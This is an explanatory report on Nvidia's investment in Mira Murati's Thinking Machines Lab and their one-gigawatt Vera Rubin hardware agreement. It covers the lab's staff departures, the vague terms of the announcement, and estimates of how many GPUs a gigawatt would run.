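# Nvidia's investment in Thinking Machines Lab and the one-gigawatt Vera Rubin agreement

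## The two companies before the agreement

Nvidia is an American company that designs the processors used to train most of the leading AI models. Thinking Machines Lab is a far younger and smaller company, launched in February 2025 by Mira Murati, formerly chief technology officer of OpenAI, to build AI systems that other people can adapt to their own work. On 10 March 2026 the two companies announced a multiyear partnership. Thinking Machines is to install at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, Nvidia's generation of data-centre hardware after Blackwell, starting in early 2027. Nvidia also invested an undisclosed sum in Thinking Machines that both companies call "significant". At the time, Thinking Machines had about 120 employees, according to The Next Web's *NVIDIA makes ‘significant investment’ in Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026), and larger rivals had been hiring away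 its founders for five months.

### GPUs, training and gigawatts

A graphics processing unit (GPU) was originally a chip for drawing images, which requires repeating the same small calculation for millions of pixels. It has thousands of simple cores that do the same arithmetic side by side, whereas an ordinary processor has a few dozen powerful cores that work through varied instructions. The GPU's design also suits AI models. A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a computer produces an answer by repeatedly multiplying the input by large grids of those numbers. Most of the multiplications within a grid do not depend on one another, so a GPU can do them at the same time.

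Training sets a model's weights. The computer feeds the model a stretch of text and compares its prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word) with the actual one. It then works out which way to move each weight to reduce the error, and moves them all slightly. By a common rule of thumb, this takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to trace the error back. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. One GPU that sustained a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 190 years, and ten thousand would need a week if they lost no time waiting for one another. In practice they do lose time, because they must keep exchanging their corrections to the weights, so the links between chips matter nearly as much as the chips themselves.

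Serving, also called inference, runs the finished model for users. The weights no longer change, so each token takes only the first two operations per parameter, but the work continues as long as people use the model and grows with the number of users. Training and serving compete for the same machines. In *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (2026), Kahn and Goldman note that established labs often complain of having too little data-centre capacity to do research, train new models and serve existing customers all at once. If it can get GPUs, a young lab with few customers can use most of them for research.

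Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower task or set of data. *Meet Thinking Machines Lab* (Rumage, 2026) gives the examples of a medical researcher who studies rare diseases and a legal team that works under one industry's regulations. Full control over the process requires access to the model's weights. Some developers keep their weights private and let customers use the model only through the developer's servers. Others release open weights, which anyone may download, run and change. Even with open weights, fine-tuning is hard because a team has to rent or assemble a cluster of GPUs, write the code that coordinates them and start again when a machine fails halfway through. Thinking Machines' first product, Tinker, is a service that handles this infrastructure work.

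AI companies measure hardware on this scale in gigawatts because chip performance varies too much between generations for chip counts to be very useful, and because electricity is often harder to obtain than chips. A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. How much computing it supports depends on the hardware's efficiency and on whether the figure covers the whole site or only the computers. If cooling and other loads use a quarter as much power as the computers, a gigawatt for the whole site leaves 800 megawatts for the computers. The Next Web describes the Thinking Machines commitment as a gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems and does not mention cooling.

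### Murati's departure from OpenAI and the new company

Murati was already well known when she left OpenAI. She had run the company for a few days in November 2023 after the board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman. Fortune (2024) reported that she had taken safety concerns to the board but in the end supported Altman's return. She resigned in September 2024, saying she wanted time for her own exploration. Outlook Business' *Mira Murati Exits Altman-led OpenAI, Bob McGraw and Barret Zoph Follow Suit* reports that Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a vice-president of research, also announced their exits.

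Within a month Murati was talking to investors. People close to her said she did not yet have a clear product in mind, Veeravalli writes in *Thinking Machines Lab*, a profile from the research arm of the venture capital firm Contrary. She focused on recruiting, especially from OpenAI, her former employer, where product work was crowding out research. "People who like to do research are being forced to do product," a former OpenAI employee said at the time.

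The company went public with its plans on 18 February 2025, the date of SiliconANGLE's *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati launches Thinking Machines Lab* (2025). It had about 30 researchers and engineers by then, some 20 of them from OpenAI. Murati, the chief executive, had five co-founders, all of whom had worked at OpenAI:

- John Schulman, who had co-founded OpenAI and helped to design ChatGPT, became chief scientist.
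- Barret Zoph became chief technology officer. At OpenAI he had worked on post-training, the stage that turns a raw predictor of text into a usable assistant.
- Lilian Weng had been a vice-president of research responsible for safety.
- Andrew Tulloch and Luke Metz had been senior technical staff who worked on large-scale training infrastructure and evaluation.

Thinking Machines is a public benefit corporation, an American company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI and Anthropic have the same form, but Thinking Machines differs in who makes the decisions. Rumage reports that Murati's votes outweigh those of the rest of the board, and The Next Web's *Thinking Machines is in talks to raise $6bn, The Information reports* (2026) says that her control extends to major corporate decisions whatever the other directors do. Neither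 the public purpose nor a seat on the board therefore puts much practical check on her.

### Meta's offers and the $50 billion round

Investors put $2 billion into Thinking Machines Lab in mid-2025, valuing it at $12 billion before it had released a product. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, wanted to buy the company outright, but Murati refused. The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) puts the reported offer at $1 billion, which is hard to reconcile with what investors paid that summer. Meta then tried to hire the company's staff instead. Veeravalli writes that it approached more than a dozen researchers there in August 2025, and that all of them refused at first.

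Tulloch joined Meta in October 2025 after earlier turning down an offer, becoming the first co-founder to leave Thinking Machines. A company spokesperson said he was leaving for personal reasons. The offer he had turned down was reportedly worth up to $1.5 billion over six years, a figure Meta called "ridiculous", according to The Decoder's *Mark Zuckerberg still seeks AI talent as Meta hires Andrew Tulloch*. The terms he accepted are not public.

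By November the company was seeking about $5 billion more at a valuation of about $50 billion, four times its summer valuation. It did not get the money. It is unclear when the talks ended. Veeravalli still described the round as unfinished on 29 January 2026, while The Next Web, looking back in September, says that the talks did not close, partly because of departures, and that investors had walked away ten months earlier. That would place their refusal in about November 2025, when Tulloch was the only co-founder to have left, so doubts about the price must have played some part before the larger exodus began. The exodus made things worse, and The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus* cites reporting by The Information that investors had grown uneasy by mid-January.

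### The departures of January 2026

By his own account, Zoph had contacted Altman about returning to OpenAI as early as October 2025. In the second week of January, he, Metz and Sam Schoenholz, a researcher from the founding team, met Murati. They told her they were unhappy with the company's direction and proposed that Zoph have the final say on technical decisions. Murati replied that she was unhappy with Zoph's productivity. By then, the three had held talks with OpenAI and Meta about moving together.

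On 14 January Murati dismissed Zoph, and at 4:13 p.m. she announced that Soumith Chintala would replace him as chief technology officer. Chintala co-created PyTorch, a widely used open-source toolkit for building AI models, and had joined from Meta two months earlier. At 5:11 p.m. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, announced that OpenAI had hired Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz.

Murati reportedly told staff that she had dismissed Zoph for "unethical conduct". But Simo wrote to OpenAI's employees that Zoph had told Murati on the Monday that he was thinking of leaving, that she fired him on the Wednesday, and that OpenAI did not share the concerns about his ethics. Kahn and Goldman got no on-record answer from Zoph or either company. By the end of the week, two more researchers were leaving, Lia Guy for OpenAI and Ian O'Connell.

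Thinking Machines had $2 billion and a famous founder, but people still left. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with the staff told Kahn and Goldman that the reason was mostly money, and that OpenAI was offering "insane packages". Shares in a young lab are also a riskier form of pay than shares in Meta or Google, or in OpenAI, which was already talking about a stock-market listing. The same researcher said staff had been frustrated by an unclear product plan, though this had eased by January. Kahn and Goldman add that a shortage of GPUs may have played a part, because Nvidia gives priority to customers who buy in volume and young labs may not get enough for the research their people want to do. This is the reporters' inference about such labs in general, and no departing employee is on record as giving it as a reason. The gigawatt of new hardware in the March agreement would address such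 a shortage, but not the competition from Meta's pay.

### Who was left by late 2026

Employees kept leaving through the spring. Many early employees were reaching their "one-year cliff", the point at which start-up workers first own some of their promised shares and can keep them if they leave. Business Insider's *Mira Murati's AI dream team got their stock options* (2026) counted 13 departures from a founding team of 42, based on LinkedIn profiles and four sources. Seven had gone to Meta, five to OpenAI and one to Elon Musk's xAI. Those who went to Meta included Joshua Gross, who had helped build Tinker. One person who left, and who had discussed offers with colleagues, said that some were worth nine figures, spread over several years and paid partly in shares.

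This count probably gave rise to the claim, still circulating in November 2026, that a third of the company's team has left. The American Bazaar, summarising Business Insider, at one point wrote of a third of "the team" rather than the founding team, which readers could easily take to mean all staff. The company had grown to more than 150 people by May. If the 13 who left had stayed, they would have made up about 8% of the staff.

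Weng left in July 2026, and 14 of the 42 founding team members are now known to have left. Constantin (2026) reports in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* that she gave stress and illness as her reasons and returned to OpenAI within days to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Only two of the six co-founders, Murati and Schulman, remain.

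| Co-founder | Left Thinking Machines | First destination |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Tulloch | October 2025 | Meta |
| Barret Zoph | January 2026 | OpenAI |
| Luke Metz | January 2026 | OpenAI |
| Lilian Weng | July 2026 | OpenAI |

Two of the four have moved again. Zoph went to Google. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Tulloch was leaving Meta, having waited until it launched its new Muse models.

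Turnover of this kind is common among AI labs. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic in a single month. Thinking Machines also recruits from its rivals, including Meta. Carina Hong, who runs the start-up Axiom Math, told Business Insider that Thinking Machines tries harder than any other company to hire away her researchers. But Google can absorb such losses more easily because it has thousands of researchers. Thinking Machines lost its original chief technology officer while it was trying to raise $5 billion, and the team that released its own Inkling models in July 2026 worked under his replacement.

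### Nvidia as supplier and investor

Nvidia first became known for video game graphics cards and now earns most of its revenue from data centres. It designs the chips, has other companies make them, and increasingly sells them as complete racks, with the processors, the links between them and the software to run them. Its customers include cloud companies, which rent the machines out, and AI labs that build their own data centres. Google, which has its own AI chips, called TPUs, depends on Nvidia much less than other large developers do. If a lab has no chips of its own, how much research it does can depend on how soon Nvidia fills its orders.

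Nvidia also invests in companies that buy or rent its hardware. It became a shareholder in Thinking Machines in the 2025 seed round, before the March agreement, and has also backed other AI developers and Nscale, a data-centre company. According to The Next Web, Nvidia benefits twice, because it earns money on the chips and owns part of a company that may keep needing them. Critics see the arrangement as circular, since the supplier pays for its own sales. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, invested in the same seed round, so both chipmakers were shareholders when Thinking Machines committed to a gigawatt of Nvidia's machines.

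## What was agreed on 10 March 2026

The only public record of the agreement's terms is a joint announcement, which Thinking Machines Lab (2026) and Nvidia each posted on their websites. The two versions are almost identical except for the order of the companies' names. All the terms are in four sentences, and the rest is a quotation from each chief executive and a closing paragraph about expanding human capability. Neither company has published a contract, and the announcement has no price, site or end date. The companies also did not state who will own the hardware, whether either may make similar deals with the other's competitors, or what happens if one of them fails to meet its commitments.

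### One gigawatt and its uses

The companies announce a "multi-year" partnership "to deploy at least one gigawatt" of Vera Rubin systems. They give no timetable for reaching that minimum, so a tenth of a gigawatt in 2027 and the rest by 2031 would fit the wording. They also do not say whether the figure includes cooling and other site loads. Vera Rubin is a generation of hardware rather than a single product. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia makes ‘significant’ investment in Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines* (2026) lists two kinds of Rubin accelerator, one of them specialised for part of the work of serving models, and the announcement does not specify a mix.

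The same sentence lists two uses, "frontier model training" and "platforms delivering customizable AI at scale". The first means training models that can compete with the most capable ones available. The second fits Tinker and any similar service that might follow it. The split matters financially because customers pay to use a platform, while training costs money long before it earns any. The companies gave no split, and reporters described the uses differently. LexisNexis' *AI startup Thinking Machines clinches capital and a major chip supply deal*, a repost of a Reuters story, says the computing will go "primarily" to training. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia to Invest in Thinking Machines Lab and Supply AI Chips* (2026) mentions training and running models without ranking them.

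The sentence does not oblige Thinking Machines to produce a frontier model. By March 2026 the company had released only Tinker, and Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026) noted that the company had not said when it would release its own models.

### Why "deploy" does not settle who buys

Deploying hardware means installing it and putting it to work. A lab can deploy machines it has bought or machines it rents from a cloud company or a lender. The difference is large at this scale, because a lab that buys has to find the money at the start and bears the loss if newer chips make the machines obsolete. Renting spreads the cost and may let the lab give up the machines when the contract ends.

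Nvidia uses the word "deploy" loosely. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, chief financial officer Colette Kress said Amazon's cloud business was "deploying" two million more GPUs on top of the large stock it already operates. Minutes later she used "deployment" for a campus in Portsmouth where Nvidia had secured the land, power and building shells through SoftBank Energy, and where OpenAI will use the machines. The March announcement is vaguer still because it does not specify which of the two companies will do the deploying.

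Reporters used their own verbs for what the announcement left unspecified. Axios wrote that Thinking Machines had "committed to use" the computing. Reuters wrote "procure", which could include renting. SiliconANGLE wrote "purchase" and added that the companies had revealed that Thinking Machines would buy billions of dollars' worth of hardware, a statement that does not appear in the announcement.

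The Financial Times reported that the chip supply arrangement alone was worth tens of billions of dollars, according to The Next Web. This is the strongest sign that the commitment is large, but it does not show who will pay Nvidia. The Next Web does not give the source of the figure, which could be someone who has seen the terms, or the estimate by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs up to $50 billion. Thinking Machines had raised little more than $2 billion by then, so it could not have paid that much from its own funds. That makes renting, or buying with borrowed money, more likely than an outright purchase.

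Thinking Machines already rents Nvidia machines. On 22 April, Google Cloud (2026) announced a new agreement to supply the company with more computing, including GB300 NVL72 racks from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. In early tests, these racks trained and served models twice as fast as the previous generation of GPUs. SiliconANGLE's *Google Cloud inks AI infrastructure deal with Thinking Machines* (2026) reports that a source told TechCrunch the deal was worth "single-digit billions". Blackwell machines do not count towards the gigawatt of Vera Rubin. But Google Cloud is also preparing to rent out Vera Rubin machines, so it could host part of the gigawatt, though none of the three companies has said it will.

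The March partnership evidently does not stop Thinking Machines from renting computing from one of Nvidia's rivals, since the April agreement is with Google, which designs competing AI chips. The April agreement does not show whether Thinking Machines may use a rival's chips, because the GPUs that Google Cloud named were Nvidia's.

### A target for early 2027

In the second sentence, deployment "is targeted for early next year". A buyer can usually claim compensation or cancel if the supplier misses a delivery date set in the contract, but a target is only what the parties hope to do. The unpublished contract may well contain firm dates, but on the public wording neither company would owe the other anything if the machines came late.

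It is also unclear from the sentence whether deployment has to begin or be complete by then. Axios and Reuters both took early 2027 as the start date, which is surely right, since filling a gigawatt of data centre in a few months would be extraordinary.

Meeting the target depends first on Nvidia's production. In Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in May, Kress said shipments of production Vera Rubin systems would start in the company's third quarter, and she later reported that they began in August. She expected supply to remain a bottleneck at least until the end of Nvidia's fiscal 2028, in January 2028. Thinking Machines is therefore due to receive its first systems during this shortage, and the companies have not said whether Nvidia has reserved any for it.

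The machines also need a building with enough power. Huang told analysts in August that land, power and a building shell are often two or three years away. On that estimate, a search that began in March 2026 would end in 2028 or 2029. Early 2027 is realistic only if Thinking Machines or its host already had a site well under way when the companies announced the agreement, or if the first installation is small enough to fit into an existing site.

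### Joint engineering and open models

One of the two further aims in the third sentence is "an effort to design training and serving systems for NVIDIA architectures". Here, a training system coordinates the GPUs during training, and a serving system distributes users' requests among them. SiliconANGLE pointed out that the companies had not specified whether the systems would be hardware or software. "Serving system" usually refers to software, and Nvidia already has an open-source one called Dynamo. Axios described the work more narrowly, as optimising Thinking Machines' products for Nvidia's chips.

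The companies committed only to an "effort", which obliges them to try, and set no deliverable or deadline. They also did not say who would own the resulting code or whether other labs could use it. Both still have reason to want the work done. Thinking Machines would get more out of each GPU, and Nvidia would gain a customer whose software fits its chips closely and would be expensive to move to AMD's or Google's.

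The other aim is to "broaden access to frontier AI and open models" for businesses, research institutions and scientists. This is the loosest of the terms, and does not require Thinking Machines to release any model's weights or Nvidia to give researchers computing time.

Nvidia (2026) took a first step on 16 March, when it launched the Nemotron Coalition, in which eight AI companies, including Thinking Machines, Mistral AI and Perplexity, are to help develop open models. Mistral and Nvidia are building the first model, and the other members are to contribute data, evaluations and expertise. For Thinking Machines, Nvidia listed only "data collaboration". The press release ends with a disclaimer that its statements are not a "commitment, promise, or legal obligation".

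Murati also spoke that month on a panel about open models at GTC, Nvidia's conference. According to Briski's *The Future of AI Is Open and Proprietary*, she argued that the study of AI "cannot be done completely in the large labs" and that openness advances the science. Thinking Machines went further than the March announcement required when it released the weights of its Inkling models in July.

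### The investment

The announcement says that Nvidia "has also made a significant investment" in Thinking Machines. This is the only term in the past tense, so Nvidia had apparently completed the investment, or at least signed for it, before the announcement, while the gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems and the joint engineering were still to come. Bloomberg Law confirms that this investment was separate from the one Nvidia made in 2025, and says that Nvidia did not disclose the terms.

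It is hard to tell how much a "significant" investment is when the two companies differ so much in size. During the quarter in which it announced the deal, Nvidia spent $18.6 billion on stakes that do not trade on a public market, mostly in private companies (Nvidia, 2026). Thinking Machines had raised roughly a ninth of that since its founding. The companies did not say what kind of shares Nvidia received, whether it gained any say in decisions, or whether it will invest more as the machines are installed. SiliconANGLE could not establish whether the investment had raised Thinking Machines' valuation above its 2025 level of $12 billion.

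Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, stated two days after the announcement that it had advised Thinking Machines on "both the partnership and the investment", and called them "transactions", in the plural. The same team of lawyers worked on both, so the two were probably negotiated together, with separate documents for each. This does not show that either was conditional on the other. It also does not prove that the one-gigawatt agreement is binding, because law firms also draft letters of intent, which commit the parties to little beyond further talks.

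### How people explained the deal at the time

The two chief executives spoke in general terms, and neither explained why a company of about 120 people needed a gigawatt of computing capacity. Murati said that the partnership would speed up work on "AI that people can shape and make their own". Huang praised the company's "world-class team", a pointed phrase so soon after the January departures.

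Observers mostly took the size of the commitment as a sign of ambition. Axios wrote that only the largest labs had approached a gigawatt, and concluded that Murati meant to compete with them rather than just build tools for other companies' models. The Daily Upside's *Nvidia Partnership Hints at Big Ambitions for Former OpenAI Tech Chief’s Startup* called the terms vague but reached the same conclusion. The commitment is fair evidence of ambition, but weaker evidence of how much computing capacity Thinking Machines will actually have, because the public wording does not show how much of the gigawatt is a firm order.

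Others saw the deal as an answer to the company's recent troubles. Noles (2026) wrote in *Mira Murati’s Startup Lands Huge Nvidia Chip Deal* that the departures had been the easiest story to tell about Thinking Machines and that the deal gave a different picture. A source close to the company told Axios that it was hiring more people from top AI labs than it was losing to rivals. The Next Web took the deal as evidence that Murati, who had refused to sell to Meta, intended to stay independent, and added that she was "no longer short of compute". The claim about compute was premature, because Nvidia did not ship production Vera Rubin systems until August, and in April Thinking Machines was still signing up for more Google Cloud capacity.

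Reuters was more wary, reporting that some analysts saw money and computing moving in a circle, as in the technology bubble of the late 1990s. It noted that Nvidia had also invested $30 billion in OpenAI and $10 billion in Anthropic, two other labs that use its chips.

### Statements since March

Neither company had announced any change to the terms by early December 2026. The announcement on Thinking Machines' website carries no correction or update.

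Nvidia has said little about the partnership since. It listed the Nemotron Coalition in the highlights of its results for that quarter, but not the Thinking Machines deal. It had listed its plan with OpenAI, for at least ten gigawatts, in the highlights of an earlier quarter. Nvidia may have left the Thinking Machines deal out simply because it is smaller.

Kress mentioned Thinking Machines once in her prepared remarks in May, in a list of labs "already building on NVIDIA", and once in August, among the developers of leading open models. In the August speech she also described Nvidia's commitments to AI labs in some detail, but gave no figure for Thinking Machines. She put OpenAI's existing and planned commitments at about 12 gigawatts, and said that Nvidia would lend its credit to support nearly two gigawatts for another lab, which she did not name.

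Huang has since resigned. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) covered the first earnings call after his resignation, on 17 November. His departure does not in itself change the agreement between the two companies, but the executive who spoke for Nvidia in March will no longer be responsible for meeting the early 2027 target.

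## How many machines one gigawatt of Vera Rubin means

Nvidia and Thinking Machines gave the size of their agreement in gigawatts and did not say how many machines that would be. The best guide is Noetra, a Japanese project that will use the same hardware. At Noetra's ratio of GPUs to power, a gigawatt would run about 196,000 GPUs in roughly 2,700 racks. Other published ratios are based on lower power use by the racks or by the rest of the data centre, and give up to 400,000 GPUs. All these figures are based on the assumption that the gigawatt consists of NVL72 racks, the main Vera Rubin machine for both training and serving.

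### Inside an NVL72 rack

An NVL72 rack is a cabinet about the size of a large refrigerator. It contains 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera processors. The Vera processors do the ordinary computing that supports the GPUs, such as preparing data and running the tools an AI agent calls. The rack has 18 trays, each with four GPUs and two Vera processors, according to ServerNews' *Supermicro начала поставки NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 с CDU на 1,8 МВт* (2026).

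Each Rubin GPU consists of two large pieces of silicon with a total of 336 billion transistors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. The GPU also has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, made of stacked memory chips, right beside the silicon. The whole rack has 20.7 terabytes of this memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up 500 gigabytes, so it is too big for one GPU's memory but fills only about a fortieth of the rack's.

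The memory's speed matters as much as its size. To produce a token, a GPU must fetch weights from memory, and when serving a model, it often spends longer fetching them than calculating. Nvidia now lists 19.2 terabytes a second per GPU. At the launch in January 2026 the figure was about 22, according to StorageReview. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, predicted in February that the first machines would fall short because memory makers were struggling to reach the speed Nvidia wanted. The listed capacity of the links between GPUs has also fallen, from 260 to 216 terabytes a second for the rack. Some sellers still quote the launch figures, which are now about a seventh too high for the memory and a fifth too high for the links.

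These links, called NVLink, let 72 GPUs work as one machine. Each GPU can exchange 3 terabytes a second with the others in its rack, but only 0.45 terabytes a second with machines outside the rack, so engineers try to keep the heaviest traffic inside a rack. A large training run can still span hundreds or thousands of racks, and the slower network between them limits how much of their computing power the run can use.

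Liquid carries the heat out of the rack. Nvidia designed the system for liquid that enters at 45°C, warm enough that outside air can often cool it again without refrigeration. According to Nvidia's guide to planning data centres, a site in Ireland might need extra cooling only in the hottest part of the year, while one in Arizona might need it for much of the year. Using less power for cooling leaves more for GPUs, so the number of machines a gigawatt can run depends partly on the climate.

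At the highest power setting, data-centre planners have to allow 227 kilowatts for each rack. GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* lists a maximum of 240 kilowatts for the company's version. Tom's Hardware reported a limit of 2,300 watts per GPU, so all 72 would use up to 166 kilowatts, nearly three-quarters of the 227. The other processors, memory, links and power conversion use the rest.

### Computing rates

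A rack's computing rate depends on how many bits it uses for each number. With fewer bits, a chip can do more calculations at once and has less data to move, but each number is less precise. The rates below come from Nvidia's specifications and are given in petaflops (thousand trillion operations a second).

| Number format | Bits per number | Per GPU | Per rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVFP4, serving | 4 | 50 | 3,600 |
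| NVFP4, training | 4 | 35 | 2,520 |
| FP8 or FP6, training | 8 or 6 | 17.5 | 1,260 |
| FP16 or BF16 | 16 | 4 | 288 |
| TF32 | 19 | 2 | 144 |
| FP32 | 32 | 0.13 | 9.4 |
| FP64 | 64 | 0.03 | 2.4 |

The rack's advertised 3.6 exaflops (3,600 petaflops), shown in the top row, applies only to serving. It is a "sparse" figure, which assumes the chip can skip some of the work because many of the numbers are zero. The training rates are "dense", meaning they don't assume any work is skipped. A lab that trains in 16-bit numbers gets at most 288 petaflops from the rack, less than a tenth of the advertised rate.

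All of these are peak rates, and real programs reach only part of them.

### From megawatts to GPUs

Noetra is a Japanese company that is building a data centre, with government support, to train models for robots and other machines. Nvidia (2026) announced on 16 July that it would have 27,500 Rubin GPUs and 13,750 Vera processors, with 140 megawatts of "data center capacity". James (2026), in *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure*, puts the number of NVL72 racks at 382, which is 27,500 divided by 72. The conversion is then simple:

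- 27,500 GPUs ÷ 140 megawatts = 196 GPUs per megawatt
- 196 × 1,000 megawatts = 196,000 GPUs per gigawatt
- 196,000 ÷ 72 = about 2,700 racks

Each rack therefore accounts for about 367 kilowatts of Noetra's capacity, though it draws only 227 kilowatts itself. Dividing a gigawatt by 227 kilowatts gives 4,400 racks, or 317,000 GPUs, but that would leave no power for cooling or anything else.

Two other published designs fall on either side of that figure. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* allows 5 megawatts for every 1,152 GPUs. Nvidia's specifications put 40,000 GPUs in a 100-megawatt data centre.

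| Basis | Kilowatts per rack | Racks per gigawatt | GPUs per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noetra, planned | 367 | 2,700 | 196,000 |
| Supermicro's blueprint | 313 | 3,200 | 230,000 |
| The racks' own maximum draw, no cooling | 227 | 4,400 | 317,000 |
| Nvidia's 100-megawatt design | 180 | 5,600 | 400,000 |

Nvidia's figure of 180 kilowatts per rack is less than the rack's maximum draw, even before counting cooling. The design depends on MaxLPS, which combines warm-liquid cooling with software that shares power among the racks. Planners normally reserve enough power for every rack to reach its maximum at once, which seldom happens. Nvidia's software redirects the unused power to other racks, and Nvidia estimates that the software and cooling together allow up to 40% more GPUs at the same site.

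But training leaves less spare power to share among GPUs than serving does, according to Nvidia's guide, because thousands of GPUs run at high load at the same time in a large training run. If Thinking Machines uses the gigawatt mainly for training, as Reuters reported, it is unlikely to run 400,000 GPUs.

### What uses the rest of the power

Noetra's 382 racks would draw at most 87 of its 140 megawatts, leaving at least 53 megawatts for everything else. Cooling and electrical losses probably take a large share of that. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centres, assumes by default in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that a whole site needs 1.2 to 1.4 times as much power at peak as its computing equipment. At Noetra, that would mean 23 to 40 megawatts for cooling and losses.

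The other 13 to 30 megawatts would have to cover network switches, storage, any other servers and a reserve. These can take up a lot of space as well as power. Nvidia's reference design for a complete Vera Rubin installation has 40 racks, but its 1,152 GPUs fill only 16 of them, at 72 to a rack. The other 24 hold storage, network equipment, extra Vera processors and Groq chips, which speed up serving. Noetra has one Vera processor for every two GPUs, the same ratio as inside an NVL72, so its published total does not seem to include any separate processor racks. If Thinking Machines wanted many such racks for running AI agents, it would have room for fewer GPUs.

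Part of the gap may also be spare capacity, since Nvidia's announcement refers to the Noetra site expanding. The announcement does not specify whether the 140 megawatts include cooling, but they probably do, because 53 megawatts would be a lot for network and storage equipment alone.

It is also unclear what the Thinking Machines gigawatt covers. The figure of 196,000 GPUs assumes a whole site. If the gigawatt covers only computing equipment and cooling is extra, Noetra's ratio gives roughly 236,000 to 275,000. The lower figure rests on a single project that is still being planned, but that project is meant for training and its figures are for a complete data centre.

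### Comparison with the largest sites of late 2026

If the gigawatt powers 196,000 GPUs, together they could perform at most about 3.4 × 10²¹ operations a second in 8-bit numbers, or 0.8 × 10²¹ in 16-bit numbers. At the 8-bit peak, they could train a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens in half an hour, though a real run would take several times longer.

Epoch AI compares sites with different chips by converting their computing capacity into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia GPU from 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains the method, which divides a chip's peak 8-bit rate by the H100's. The H100's dense rate is about 2 petaflops, so one Rubin GPU counts as nearly nine H100s and the gigawatt as about 1.7 million.

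The table compares this with the three largest sites that Epoch AI tracked in November 2026. The power figures exclude cooling, so the Vera Rubin row shows the power that would remain for computing equipment at a one-gigawatt site. The computing figure for Colossus 2 is an August estimate from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). The figures for the other two sites are projections that Epoch AI made in mid-2026, for June at New Carlisle and for November at Abilene.

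| Site | Main users | Computing equipment, megawatts | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Anthropic | 1,037 | 0.8 million |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 946 | 1.1 million |
| Stargate Abilene | OpenAI | 824 | 1.0 million |
| One gigawatt of Vera Rubin | Thinking Machines | 710–830 | 1.7 million |

If the gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems were running today at a single site, it would have more than one and a half times the computing capacity of Colossus 2. That lead is not much larger than the uncertainty in the estimates. Epoch AI expects its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

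The lead would also not last long. Epoch AI projects that Colossus 2 will reach 1.8 million H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2027, when Thinking Machines is due to install its first machines. It expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. The capacity of the largest site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. If Thinking Machines takes until 2028 to complete its gigawatt, it will have less than half the computing capacity of the largest site, and its bigger rivals use several sites each. That would still be a very large amount of computing capacity for a company with a few hundred employees at most.

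### Nvidia's efficiency claims

Nvidia has claimed much larger gains for Vera Rubin than these comparisons suggest. On 21 July it said that the Vera Rubin NVL72 produces about ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the Grace Blackwell generation (Hsiao, 2026, *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*). Nvidia compared it with the GB200 NVL72, the first Blackwell rack of this kind. The test used Kimi-K2-Thinking, an open-weights model from China, with about 32,000 tokens of input and about 8,000 of output. Nvidia describes the gain as "up to" tenfold and notes that the results may change.

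A month later, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) claimed a gain of up to thirtyfold and described tests that Nvidia had run on actual Vera Rubin machines. The tests used AgentX, a workload that SemiAnalysis built from recordings of real coding sessions. In these sessions, an AI agent calls tools and starts other agents, and its context can grow to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Nvidia ran DeepSeek V4 Pro and used the GB300 NVL72, the improved Blackwell rack that Thinking Machines already uses, as the baseline.

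The second gain is three times as large even though its baseline is the faster machine, so the difference in baselines cannot explain it. The workload is a more likely reason. In a long session, the machine has to keep its record of the earlier text accessible or compute it again, which favours a rack with faster memory and links. The model and software also differed, so neither figure can be used to check the other.

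Both figures are also maximums. An operator can set up a serving system to answer each user quickly or to handle many users at once. Nvidia compared the two racks across this range, and the largest gain it found was thirtyfold.

Nvidia made both claims about its own product. When it published the August results, SemiAnalysis had only designed the workload and had not yet reviewed the results. Nvidia was still using the lower figure in December. *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026), a report on Nvidia's conference in Washington, says the company claimed ten times the tokens for the same power.

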